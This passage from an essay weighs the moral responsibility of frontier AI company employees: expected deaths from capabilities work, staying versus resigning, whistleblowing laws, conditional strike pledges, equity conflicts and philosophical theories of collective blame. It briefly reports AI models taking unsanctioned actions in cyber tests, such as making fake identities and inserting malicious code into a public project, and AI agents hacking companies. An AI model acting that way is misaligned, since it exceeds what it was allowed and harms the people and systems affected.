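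These games were played for small sums and can't show that any particular employee is fooling herself. People who earn their living by warning about AI have an interest in the opposite answer. A bias that someone doesn't notice also isn't a knowing fault, so Rosen would not blame an employee for it. But AI researchers know that such biases exist, and one way to reduce them takes little time. In a later study of the same lawsuit, Babcock and two colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. It is reasonable to expect someone who may be endangering billions of people to write a similar list.

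### When experts disagree

An employee might answer that many distinguished scientists think the danger is negligible, and that she can't be at fault for agreeing with them when she isn't qualified to overrule them. This is a fair excuse for a cook at the company. It is less convincing from a researcher, who is one of the experts and could equally well defer to the scientists who disagree.

Disagreement among experts doesn't justify acting as if the more comfortable side were right. Suppose an engineer is 80% confident in sceptical experts who put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and 20% confident in others who put it at 10%. Her own estimate should be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is more than twenty times the sceptics' figure. For her estimate to be as low as 0.2%, she would have to be 99% sure that the sceptics were right, and few people who have looked at the question honestly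 are that sure.

Alexander Guerrero defends a stricter view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person is to blame for eating meat if she knows that she doesn't know whether the animal had significant moral status. If such a principle applied to every slight doubt, people could do very little without being to blame. It is more plausible when the possible harm is enormous and a person can easily decline to take part, as most AI researchers can.

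How much an employee has to find out should depend on her job. Rosen himself says that an expert who makes high-stakes decisions may be at fault for not knowing things that are extremely hard to know. The head of pretraining should know the arguments on both sides in detail and be able to say what evidence would make him stop. A product engineer should at least have read the best case against her work and asked a critic about it. Neither has to agree with Hubinger. If an employee studies Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments alongside their opponents' and sincerely concludes that the danger is tiny, she has an excuse even if she is wrong.

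An engineer also has to keep checking her beliefs about what AI systems will do. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project. An engineer who decided in 2023 that AI systems would never do such things had some excuse at the time, but she now needs a better reason to believe it.

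## Staying to reduce the harm, speaking out, or leaving

An engineer who has checked her beliefs and concluded that the danger is real can stay and try to make the work safer, tell the public what worries her, or resign. Hubinger and Drake Thomas stayed and Coxon left, although all three take the danger seriously. Those who stay usually defend their choice by saying that they do more good than harm inside the company.

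### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he put the chance of catastrophe in double digits. His job was to help write the constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI model to have. Carlsmith thought this might be the most useful work he could do, and he wanted to find out by trying it.

Carlsmith admits that a better constitution won't help much if the danger comes mostly from disobedient AI. Anyone can write a rule telling an AI not to take over the world, but building an AI that obeys the rule is hard. He answers that obedient AI can be dangerous too, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he had asked for. He also expects many unclear cases between obeying the constitution and flagrantly breaking it.

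On balance, Carlsmith thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it learns, set an example for its rivals and support regulation. But he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing such things even when they would cripple its business.

He also thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. New employees usually help their employer do more of what it already does, so at a harmful company they should expect to do harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. Philip Morris did enormous harm, but in 1994 Victor DeNoble told Congress what he had learned about nicotine in the company's laboratory. The public probably gained more from his research than the company did.

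Carlsmith took precautions. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He planned to live so that he could afford to leave, and he promised that if he came to think taking the job was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race alone, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

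The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives broadly similar advice. In a guide substantially revised in August 2024, it says some jobs at frontier AI companies may be among the best ways to reduce the danger, while others may be extremely harmful. It recommends considering safety research, information security and some policy work. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly brings transformative AI closer, and it thinks training ever larger models does this most.

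This is largely compatible with MacAskill and Todd's advice, also for 80,000 Hours, to avoid seriously harmful jobs in nearly all cases, because that advice is mainly about harm the job itself does. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a model isn't doing harmful work, even if her employer is. Maya can't say the same, because her job is to make the next model more capable.

### How safety work can make things worse

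Some critics think safety researchers at these companies also do harm. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more like the ones they preferred. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn erratic text predictors into chatbots that companies could sell, and the success of ChatGPT attracted much of the money that now pays for the AI race.

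Suppose a safety researcher speeds up the race half as much as Maya, which would cause 3,280 expected deaths by the earlier estimate. To offset these deaths, she would have to lower the chance of extinction by about four in ten million. If 2,000 researchers each did this, together they would cut the risk from 10% to 9.92%. That seems a modest target for so many talented people, though nobody can measure whether they have met it.

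Safety researchers' reputation may do more harm than their research. Lawmakers may assume a company has the danger under control because respected safety researchers work there. In the earlier example, an extra year of safety research cut the risk by one percentage point. If false reassurance made governments act late and the world lost just one month of that research, the 2,000 researchers would have to do about twice as much good to offset the harm.

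Outsiders also worry about lending credibility. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an essay on why leading AI researchers are deserting their companies, the Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026) writes that Anthropic invited dozens of religious scholars to discuss its models' morals. The Catholic writer Luke Burgis declined, suspecting that the company wanted moral credibility for a course it had already chosen. A safety researcher can reduce this harm by saying publicly what she thinks of her company's plans, as Hubinger did.

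People who join a company to change it may also find their own views changing, because of the pay and because they spend every day with colleagues who believe in the work. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined, so he and his readers can at least see whether those views shift. A researcher who has published nothing could write down which events would make her leave and give the list to a friend outside the industry.

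### Jim and the camp guard

Even if staying does more good than harm, a moral constraint might forbid it. In the same essay as George the chemist, Bernard Williams describes Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of the villagers if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

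Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to any theory that made this obvious. The villagers all want Jim to accept, which helps his case, because each has a 95% chance of living if he does and will die if he doesn't. Jim can also see what will happen if he refuses, and he has to act only once.

*What Deontological Bars?* mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would take a job as a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. If an average guard beats 100 prisoners a month, the new guard would spare ten and beat ninety. The prisoners may well prefer him to an average guard, just as the villagers preferred Jim's help, but applying for the job still seems terrible.

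One reason is that the guard has to keep hurting people as long as he has the job. His prediction about himself is also doubtful, because people often grow used to cruelty. But these can't be the only reasons. If he took the job to smuggle out one prisoner in ten, many people would call him a hero, even though he would still be guarding the other nine. The gentler guard, by contrast, does no good except to commit slightly less of the evil he signed up for.

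AI companies don't set out to hurt anyone, so their employees are far from being camp guards. But the contrast between the two guards helps distinguish Hubinger's defence from Maya's. Hubinger's daily work tries to reduce the danger, while Maya's makes the models more capable. If she defends her work by saying that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, she is arguing like the gentler guard.

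Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* looks for a rule for when a constraint still applies after other people start breaking it. The rule "Act as everyone should act" would require Ukraine to disband its army, since a world without armies would be more peaceful. A rule against being the first to break a working norm would let Ukraine keep its army. But it would also let Alexander spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, because many other people already spread misinformation.

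Alexander settles on a stricter rule, that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that their enemies would take advantage of their cooperation. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because Russia would exploit its absence, but Alexander may not spread misinformation, because other bloggers' lies aren't an attack on him and he can stay honest without automatically losing.

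Alexander considers any norm against supporting AI companies thoroughly broken because tens of thousands of people already work for them. He concludes that people who support the most careful company aren't violating a constraint. But he notices that the same reasoning would permit the gentler guard to take the job. He thinks we could forbid that only by following rules as if everyone else followed them too, which would also require Ukraine to disarm.

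He may have conceded too much, because the guard's job fails the test he applies to misinformation. The other guards aren't attacking the applicant, who loses nothing by staying away. AI is a harder case, since a reckless company's superintelligence might kill the careful people along with everyone else. That gives them something like Ukraine's reason not to disarm alone. But Ukraine's army mainly threatens invaders, whereas a careful AI company endangers billions of people who have attacked nobody. Self-defence could hardly justify endangering them unless it left them safer overall. So even under Alexander's rule, the company has to show that it lowers the total risk.

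### What insiders have achieved

The case for staying depends partly on whether employees can change what their companies do. Employees have helped write their companies' safety policies, and one company's policy can influence the others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable policies by May 2024. But the companies have since weakened or abandoned some important commitments.

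| Commitment | What happened later |
|---|---|
| In June 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. | Google removed the promise in February 2025. |
| In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. | OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. |
| In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. | In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did. |
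| In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out safeguards against catastrophic risks. | In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |

Google's employees could take much of the credit for its promise, which lasted less than seven years. About 4,000 of them had signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen had resigned.

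Safety teams have also had trouble keeping their leaders. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In October 2024 the company disbanded another team that studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI.

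Keeping most of the abandoned promises could have set the companies back a long way in the race, which supports Carlsmith's doubts about expecting large sacrifices. Insiders have had more success with less demanding measures, such as testing models and publishing the results. Anthropic's 2026 revision itself committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release is better evidence that safety concerns can affect a valuable product, although a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt.

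Researchers also seem to have influenced their companies' politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also facing a public backlash, so the researchers can't claim all the credit. But executives probably don't ignore them, because they are scarce and expensive to replace.

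That influence helps to justify staying only for people who use it. A senior researcher who says she can do more good inside, but never objects to anything, is like a member of parliament who says he is keeping his seat so he can vote against a bad law, then doesn't turn up for the vote.

### Rotblat and the petitioners

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 to help build the atomic bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he was back in Britain early the next year.

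He had taken part because of a rival, so his reason lapsed when the rival dropped out. AI employees who justify their work by pointing to a rival could decide in advance what would count as that rival dropping out, such as a treaty it signs or evidence that it is years behind. Otherwise they can always find another rival, as the leaders of the bomb project did.

Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb, which the Americans first tested in July 1945. It couldn't persuade his colleagues either, because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with them. The authorities suspected him of spying and let people believe he was leaving out of concern for his wife in Poland. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

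Rotblat says that many of the colleagues who had scruples stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and planned to argue about its future afterwards. Some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Some who stayed on the project objected. In Chicago, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, which 不懂经 dates to 17 July 1945, before the attack on Hiroshima. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Groves's office held on to the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. By then the army had the bomb and no longer needed the petitioners, who would have had more power a year earlier.

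The scientists had more success after the war, when many of them campaigned against military control of atomic energy. Congress gave control to a civilian commission in 1946. Politicians listened to the scientists partly because they had built the bomb. People who stay may therefore gain authority that they can use later, although the scientists' authority came too late to help the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

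### Why staff have left AI companies

People have resigned from AI companies for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. The next month, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the US Defense Department, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

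David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his departure in The Atlantic in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports Robinson's view that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases. 不懂经 adds that he and his colleagues were so rushed between releases that they hardly had time to consider more fundamental changes. This weakens the defence of staying, because someone can do useful safety work every day without affecting the decision that matters most.

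New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 5 October 2026. According to 不懂经, they knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies' leaders. Jeff Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI played down the most extreme risks by stressing the benefits of AI. In his view, Anthropic stressed the risks but needed its rivals to be villains, and both companies' arguments led to building more powerful AI.

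Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the magazine that its leaders were good at listening to people's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. He described the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they gather power now by doing something dangerous and promise to use it for good later. But this debt has no due date, because a company can say it isn't time to repay as long as a rival is still racing.

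Eight people who left aren't a fair sample of everyone who joined hoping to do good, because those who feel they are succeeding have probably stayed. But the complaints of those who left fit the record of abandoned promises, and anyone who joins for the same reasons should expect the same difficulties.

### Speaking out

Employees can warn the public without resigning, but those who left OpenAI used to risk losing money if they wanted to stay free to speak. The company had told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. After a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the practice and he kept his shares. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes an open letter that thirteen current and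 former staff of the two companies published in June 2024. They asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns and for protection from retaliation.

California has since given some employees that protection. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, companies may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these provisions cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would probably protect Hubinger but not Maya. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered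 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

None of these laws gives much protection to someone who simply tells the public that the whole enterprise is too dangerous. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg as saying that Coxon was not a whistleblower, since he revealed no secret information about either company. That is true, but it is hardly a criticism of Coxon if the danger lies in what the companies do openly.

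Specific facts are still easier to act on. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot". If someone at OpenAI knew about the agents' attack on RubyGems and said nothing, she withheld a fact that lawmakers could have used. Some safety researchers say they are staying so that they can raise the alarm at the critical moment. This plan could easily fail, because companies tend to share their most sensitive information with few people. The danger may also grow without any obvious turning point, so a researcher who is waiting for better evidence could keep putting off the alarm.

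### Refusing together

An employee who leaves alone may achieve little, but thousands who stop work together could halt a training run. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back as chief executive within five days. They risked little, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and Altman's return protected the value of their shares. A strike over safety would be harder because it might lower that value.

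A strike at one company might also just give another the lead. Axios similarly reported a growing view that no company could risk slowing down alone (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) therefore took their request to the US government. They didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately, and they didn't promise to do anything themselves if the request was ignored. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which suggests that it threatened neither company.

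*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on condition that enough others do the same. If the pledge needed 5,001 signatures across all the leading companies, for example, and only 4,900 people signed, they would all keep working and nobody would lose any pay. An organiser could keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, so that employers couldn't punish the first people to sign.

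The proposal is a good test for employees like Maya, who say they would stop if everyone else did. If a well-designed pledge existed, signing it would require almost no sacrifice unless enough others signed too, and that is when they say they would stop. An employee who refused to sign would need a better reason than the futility of acting alone. She might reasonably worry about companies abroad whose staff can't safely join, or about losing her job, since it isn't clear that US labour law would protect a strike over danger to the public. But she shouldn't wait too long, because as AI systems take over more of the research, the companies will need her less and a strike will slow them down less.

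### Staying but working badly

*OpenAI employees*, a blog post written after OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, argues that staff needn't quit but should stop doing good work. It suggests that they could overlook bugs, pretend to review code and devote themselves to office politics, and it claims they would easily find other jobs if OpenAI eventually fired them.

Many readers called this dishonest. One argued that employees have agreed to work in the company's interests and let their colleagues believe every day that they are on the same side. Another replied that employees have agreed only to do certain work for pay, and the author added that OpenAI's leaders broke the bargain first by abandoning its original mission. But a company's broken promises give its staff a reason to leave or protest openly, not to deceive their colleagues.

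Some readers preferred working to rule, which means doing only what the contract requires. An engineer can stop working at weekends without deceiving anyone, but it would be deceptive to say she had checked code she never opened.

Deceiving an employer can be right in extreme cases. Near the end of the Second World War, Oskar Schindler ran an armaments factory that produced almost no usable shells, and he lied to the German authorities about it. He couldn't close the factory, because his Jewish workers would probably have died. An engineer at OpenAI can resign without putting anyone in danger, so she has no such reason to lie.

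Sabotage could also make AI more dangerous. A bug that an engineer ignores might be in the software that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment. Even if she slows only the capabilities work, her managers might misjudge what the model can do. The public needs everyone who handles dangerous systems to report faults honestly, even people who think nobody should have built them.

### What to do with the shares

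Employees who stay also have to decide what to do about their shares. Suppose a safety researcher owns $10 million of her company's stock and believes a model should be delayed. If she expects the stock to fall by 5% when she recommends the delay, she expects her honest advice to cost her $500,000.

One of Carlsmith's readers asked him why he was comfortable taking equity when he might have to judge whether a model was safe. An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their own decisions, and that social influence from colleagues was a much bigger source of bias. The employee had pledged half the shares to charity, but admitted that a pledge leaves some bias, because donors want their charities to have more money. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

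The second reader was right, and other professions don't rely on people to notice their own bias. US rules forbid accountants to own shares in a company whose books they audit, however honest they are. AI companies could likewise pay the people who judge whether a model is safe entirely in cash. A researcher who can't get paid this way could commit in advance to sell her shares on fixed dates, so that she can't time the sales to suit her own recommendations.

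Someone who leaves but keeps her shares still profits if the race continues, so she has a reason to criticise it less. Selling them removes that reason, though it doesn't take money from the company, because another investor buys them. Giving the proceeds to independent safety research would be a way to make amends if her work was wrong, but it wouldn't make the work right.

### What leaving costs

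Someone can be excused for staying in a harmful job if leaving would cause them enough hardship, as it would for many slaughterhouse workers. But people often exaggerate how much they would suffer for refusing to take part. Before the massacre at Józefów, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel able to take part. Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), estimates that about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once, and the commander protected them. Browning adds that in decades of trials, no defence lawyer documented a case in which a German suffered dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

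AI researchers face a much less terrible choice, because most would risk only money and status by resigning. A researcher who gives up $2 million may still have enough to live on for the rest of her life, and she can probably find another well-paid job within weeks.

Whether the cost of leaving excuses Maya also depends on how much harm she would prevent. On the earlier estimates, her work causes between 1,310 and 5,250 expected deaths after allowing for her replacement. If leaving would cost her $2 million, she would lose at most about $1,500 for each death she prevented, or about $30,000 on the much lower estimate of 66 deaths. The US Department of Transportation considers it worth spending more than $13 million to prevent one death on the roads. These figures depend on invented assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred before the money alone could excuse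 her for staying.

People who resign can also lose their friends, their place in a project they believed in and their inside knowledge of what is coming. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. Coxon told New York Magazine that staying was a way of coping with powerlessness, because someone who watches the next model being trained feels a little safer. These feelings make it easier to understand why decent people stay, and we should blame them somewhat less than people who stay only for the money, although their feeling safer does not protect anyone else.

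Some employees have also made leaving harder for themselves. A researcher who buys a house she can afford only on an AI company's salary is in the same position as the indebted chicken grower, except that she had many more ways to earn a living. If she knew about the danger when she signed the mortgage, her debt is a poor excuse for staying.

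## The company's guilt and the employee's

An employee who could easily afford to leave may still say that the company makes the decisions. Maya didn't choose to race, and no engineer can release a model alone. Many philosophers agree that a company can be guilty in its own right. But that doesn't mean its employees are innocent, and some of them may be to blame for more than their own work.

### How a company can decide something

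Some things are true of a group but not of any of its members. A club can disband, and an electorate can choose a president, but no single person can do either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Peter French uses examples like these to argue that we can't always translate talk about groups into talk about individuals. He thinks only some groups can be guilty. He calls a company a "conglomerate", because its identity can survive the departure of all its founders, while people waiting at a bus stop are an "aggregate", only a collection of individuals.

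French thinks a company can act because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". Lecture notes from Youngstown State University describe this as a chart of the positions and levels of power in the company, but French also includes rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. If three directors agree over lunch to buy a rival, the company hasn't decided to buy it until they approve the purchase at a board meeting. Each director may vote for a private reason, such as hoping for a promotion, but the company can still have its own reason, for instance that the purchase fits its policy of expanding abroad.

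Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by thinking about majority voting. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have to decide whether their AI company's new model is safe to release. They agree that it is safe only if it reliably follows instructions and is hard for criminals to misuse.

| | Is it reliable? | Is it hard to misuse? | Is it safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
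| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the release, Ben and Carla will block it. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion that follows, it will declare the model safe, though only Ann believes this. With three conditions, the committee could even declare a model safe when all three members think it is dangerous, because each might doubt a different condition.

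If the committee took a majority vote on everything, it would accept both conditions and reject what follows from them. To stay consistent, it sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members don't hold. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have opinions of its own.

Adam Piovarchy explains in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023) that, for List and Pettit, a group deserves blame only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. On their account, Volkswagen was blameworthy for breaking emissions laws because it understood the law and could have obeyed it.

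Control is the hardest condition for a company to meet, since a company can act only through people. List and Pettit answer that a company and an employee can both be in control, in different ways. For example, a company might set its bonuses so that somebody is bound to skip a safety test, and a particular engineer then skips it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that List and Pettit never explain what a group's control consists of. They reply that philosophers haven't fully explained an individual's control either.

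### The individualist reply

Individualists hold that only people can be guilty. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous". R. S. Downie argued that groups have no moral faults because they don't make moral choices. According to a summary by Youngstown State University, John Danley replied to French by denying that companies can intend anything and doubting that organisation charts show how people in them really decide. OpenAI's board, for example, had authority over Sam Altman on paper but couldn't make his dismissal last.

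List and Pettit's example of the voting committee shows that a company can hold a view its members reject, but not that it can be guilty while they are innocent. Ben and Carla think the model is dangerous, and they know the committee is about to release it. If they keep quiet, they share the blame, and we don't need to blame the company to explain what went wrong.

Piovarchy discusses an objection by the philosopher Christopher Thompson, who points out that when we blame someone, we want them to care about the people they have hurt. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but it can't care about anyone. Piovarchy thinks it can still be blameworthy for the values its decisions express. He imagines a company whose founders design its procedures so that it can't consider environmental harm. On List and Pettit's account, this company seems to have an excuse, because it can't act on reasons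 it can't consider. But that inability is a large part of what makes the company so objectionable. Similarly, an AI company whose rules forbade the board to delay a release for safety could hardly use those rules as an excuse.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that blaming companies achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve in other ways. A court can indeed make a company pay compensation without deciding whether the company is morally guilty. But a company can outlast everyone who made its decisions. If an AI company injures people in 2027 and the staff responsible have all left by 2040, the victims may still want someone to answer for it. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning roughly that we can reason with them through their representatives and hold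 them to their word.

This argument matters more to the company's victims than to its employees. Even French, who believes companies can be guilty, says it would be presumptuous to infer from a company's guilt that its members deserve no blame. There is no fixed amount of guilt to divide between them, so blaming the company doesn't reduce any blame Maya may deserve.

### Four ways for a group to be liable

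Joel Feinberg's essay "Collective Responsibility" (1968) distinguishes four ways in which a group can be liable for harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes them in detail. In some cases the whole group is held liable for what a few members did. US Navy captains, for instance, sometimes cancel shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several have misbehaved. An AI company's shareholders are in a similar position when a court fines the company. They lose money, but the fine doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

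In other cases everyone has the same fault, but only one person's fault leads to harm. Feinberg's example, like Nagel's, is drunk driving. If one company's AI agents caused a disaster, engineers at a rival company who had been just as careless would have little reason to feel superior.

A group can also be liable because every member contributed through some fault of his own, as in a bank robbery. Feinberg would then look at how much initiative and authority each robber had.

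Feinberg's fourth arrangement is the most puzzling, because the group is at fault although no particular member is. He imagines Jesse James robbing a full train carriage. If the passengers had all rushed him, he might have shot one or two, but the others would have overpowered him. It seems wrong that so many people let one man rob them, yet none of them had a duty to go first.

AI employees who want the race to stop might compare themselves to these passengers, since none of them can stop it alone. But the passengers had only moments to act, and the first to stand up would probably have died. AI employees have had years to organise, and they could sign a conditional pledge to stop work at little risk to themselves. They also contribute to the race, while the passengers had no part in Jesse James's robbery.

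A company can do wrong even when none of its staff are cowardly or careless. Suppose a safety team tests a model with a filter that blocks requests for computer viruses. The team writes its report on a template that a former employee designed before the company had any filters, so the report omits that the tests relied on one. The product team reads that the model passed and switches the filter off for some customers. One of those customers then spreads a virus. Each person acted reasonably on the information she had, but the company should have had a way to keep its templates up to date.

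An individualist will look for the manager who should have taken care of this, and will usually find one. But a young company growing very fast may have no such manager, and its executives may have had good reason to think everything important was covered. Cases like this are possible but probably rare. They don't excuse employees who already know about a danger, since the staff in the example are innocent only because they don't know.

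### Blame for what colleagues do

Feinberg's categories leave open how much of the company's conduct an individual employee is to blame for. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Stephanie Collins and Niels de Haan (2021) compare three answers. Each member might be to blame for only her own part, for her own part and some of what the others do, or for everything the group does. They think Kutz applies the third answer too widely, because people in the same project may know little about one another and want quite different things from it.

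Collins and de Haan would extend a person's blame to her colleagues' actions only as far as three things connect her with them:

- Shared intentions: she and her colleagues plan the work together and fit their plans to one another's.
- Influence: she encourages her colleagues, or could reasonably have stopped them and didn't.
- Common knowledge: she and her colleagues know about these intentions and this influence, and know that the others know.

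If two people plot a murder face to face, all three connections are strong, and each is to blame for the whole murder. In a riot, someone who runs ahead shouting that the shops are open to loot is to blame for more than someone who slips in behind and steals a radio. On this account, a head of research who could have talked his team out of a reckless experiment shares the blame for it.

Collins and de Haan note that many large companies keep low-level employees ignorant of the harm the company does, so those employees have little to answer for beyond their own work. Staff of open and democratic organisations have more to answer for. If an AI company discusses its plans with all its researchers and listens to their objections, each of them can therefore be blamed for more, because they have a say in what the company does.

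Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of blame (what a person is to blame for) from its degree (how much she is to blame). They imagine Willing Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does. However deeply he is involved in stealing a wallet, he can't be as blameworthy as someone who contributes slightly to a genocide. They suggest, with invented numbers, that blame for the theft might range from 1 to 20 and blame for the genocide from 2,000 to 3,000. A person's own conduct determines where she falls within the range.

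The upper limit of each range makes sense, but the lower limit doesn't. If helping to endanger the whole world carries at least 2,000 points of blame, an AI company's receptionist who is even slightly at fault is a hundred times more blameworthy than the worst wallet thief. It would be better to start every range close to zero, so that people who contribute to a terrible wrong can deserve anything from slight to great blame.

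### The problem of many hands

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer supervising the loading left without making sure they were shut, and the captain assumed they were because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for warning lights on the bridge, but managers dismissed the idea. The official inquiry concluded that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. A manslaughter prosecution of the company and seven individuals collapsed in 1990.

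The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson thought we should ask what each person did and whether she had a good excuse. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which is unfair when subordinates hid the facts, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets guilty individuals escape. By that test, several people were to blame for the *Herald* disaster, though none was solely responsible.

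Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's idea to software in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of programming errors. She pointed out that people can also avoid blame by treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer. Such excuses may become more tempting as AI systems do things nobody told them to do.

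### The excuses AI developers use

Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie examined these excuses in *Excuses, excuses* (2025). They compared what AI developers had said about their moral responsibilities in existing studies with what Thompson and Nissenbaum had written about many hands. In an earlier study, *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, researchers interviewed 40 developers about the ethics of their job.

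Griffin and colleagues draw on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles. A defence lawyer, for example, may try to free a client she thinks is guilty, because a prosecutor is trying just as hard to convict him. An AI engineer could similarly say that her job is to build the model and the safety team's job is to stop her if it is dangerous. But a trial has a judge whom neither lawyer employs, while at most AI companies the same executives run both teams.

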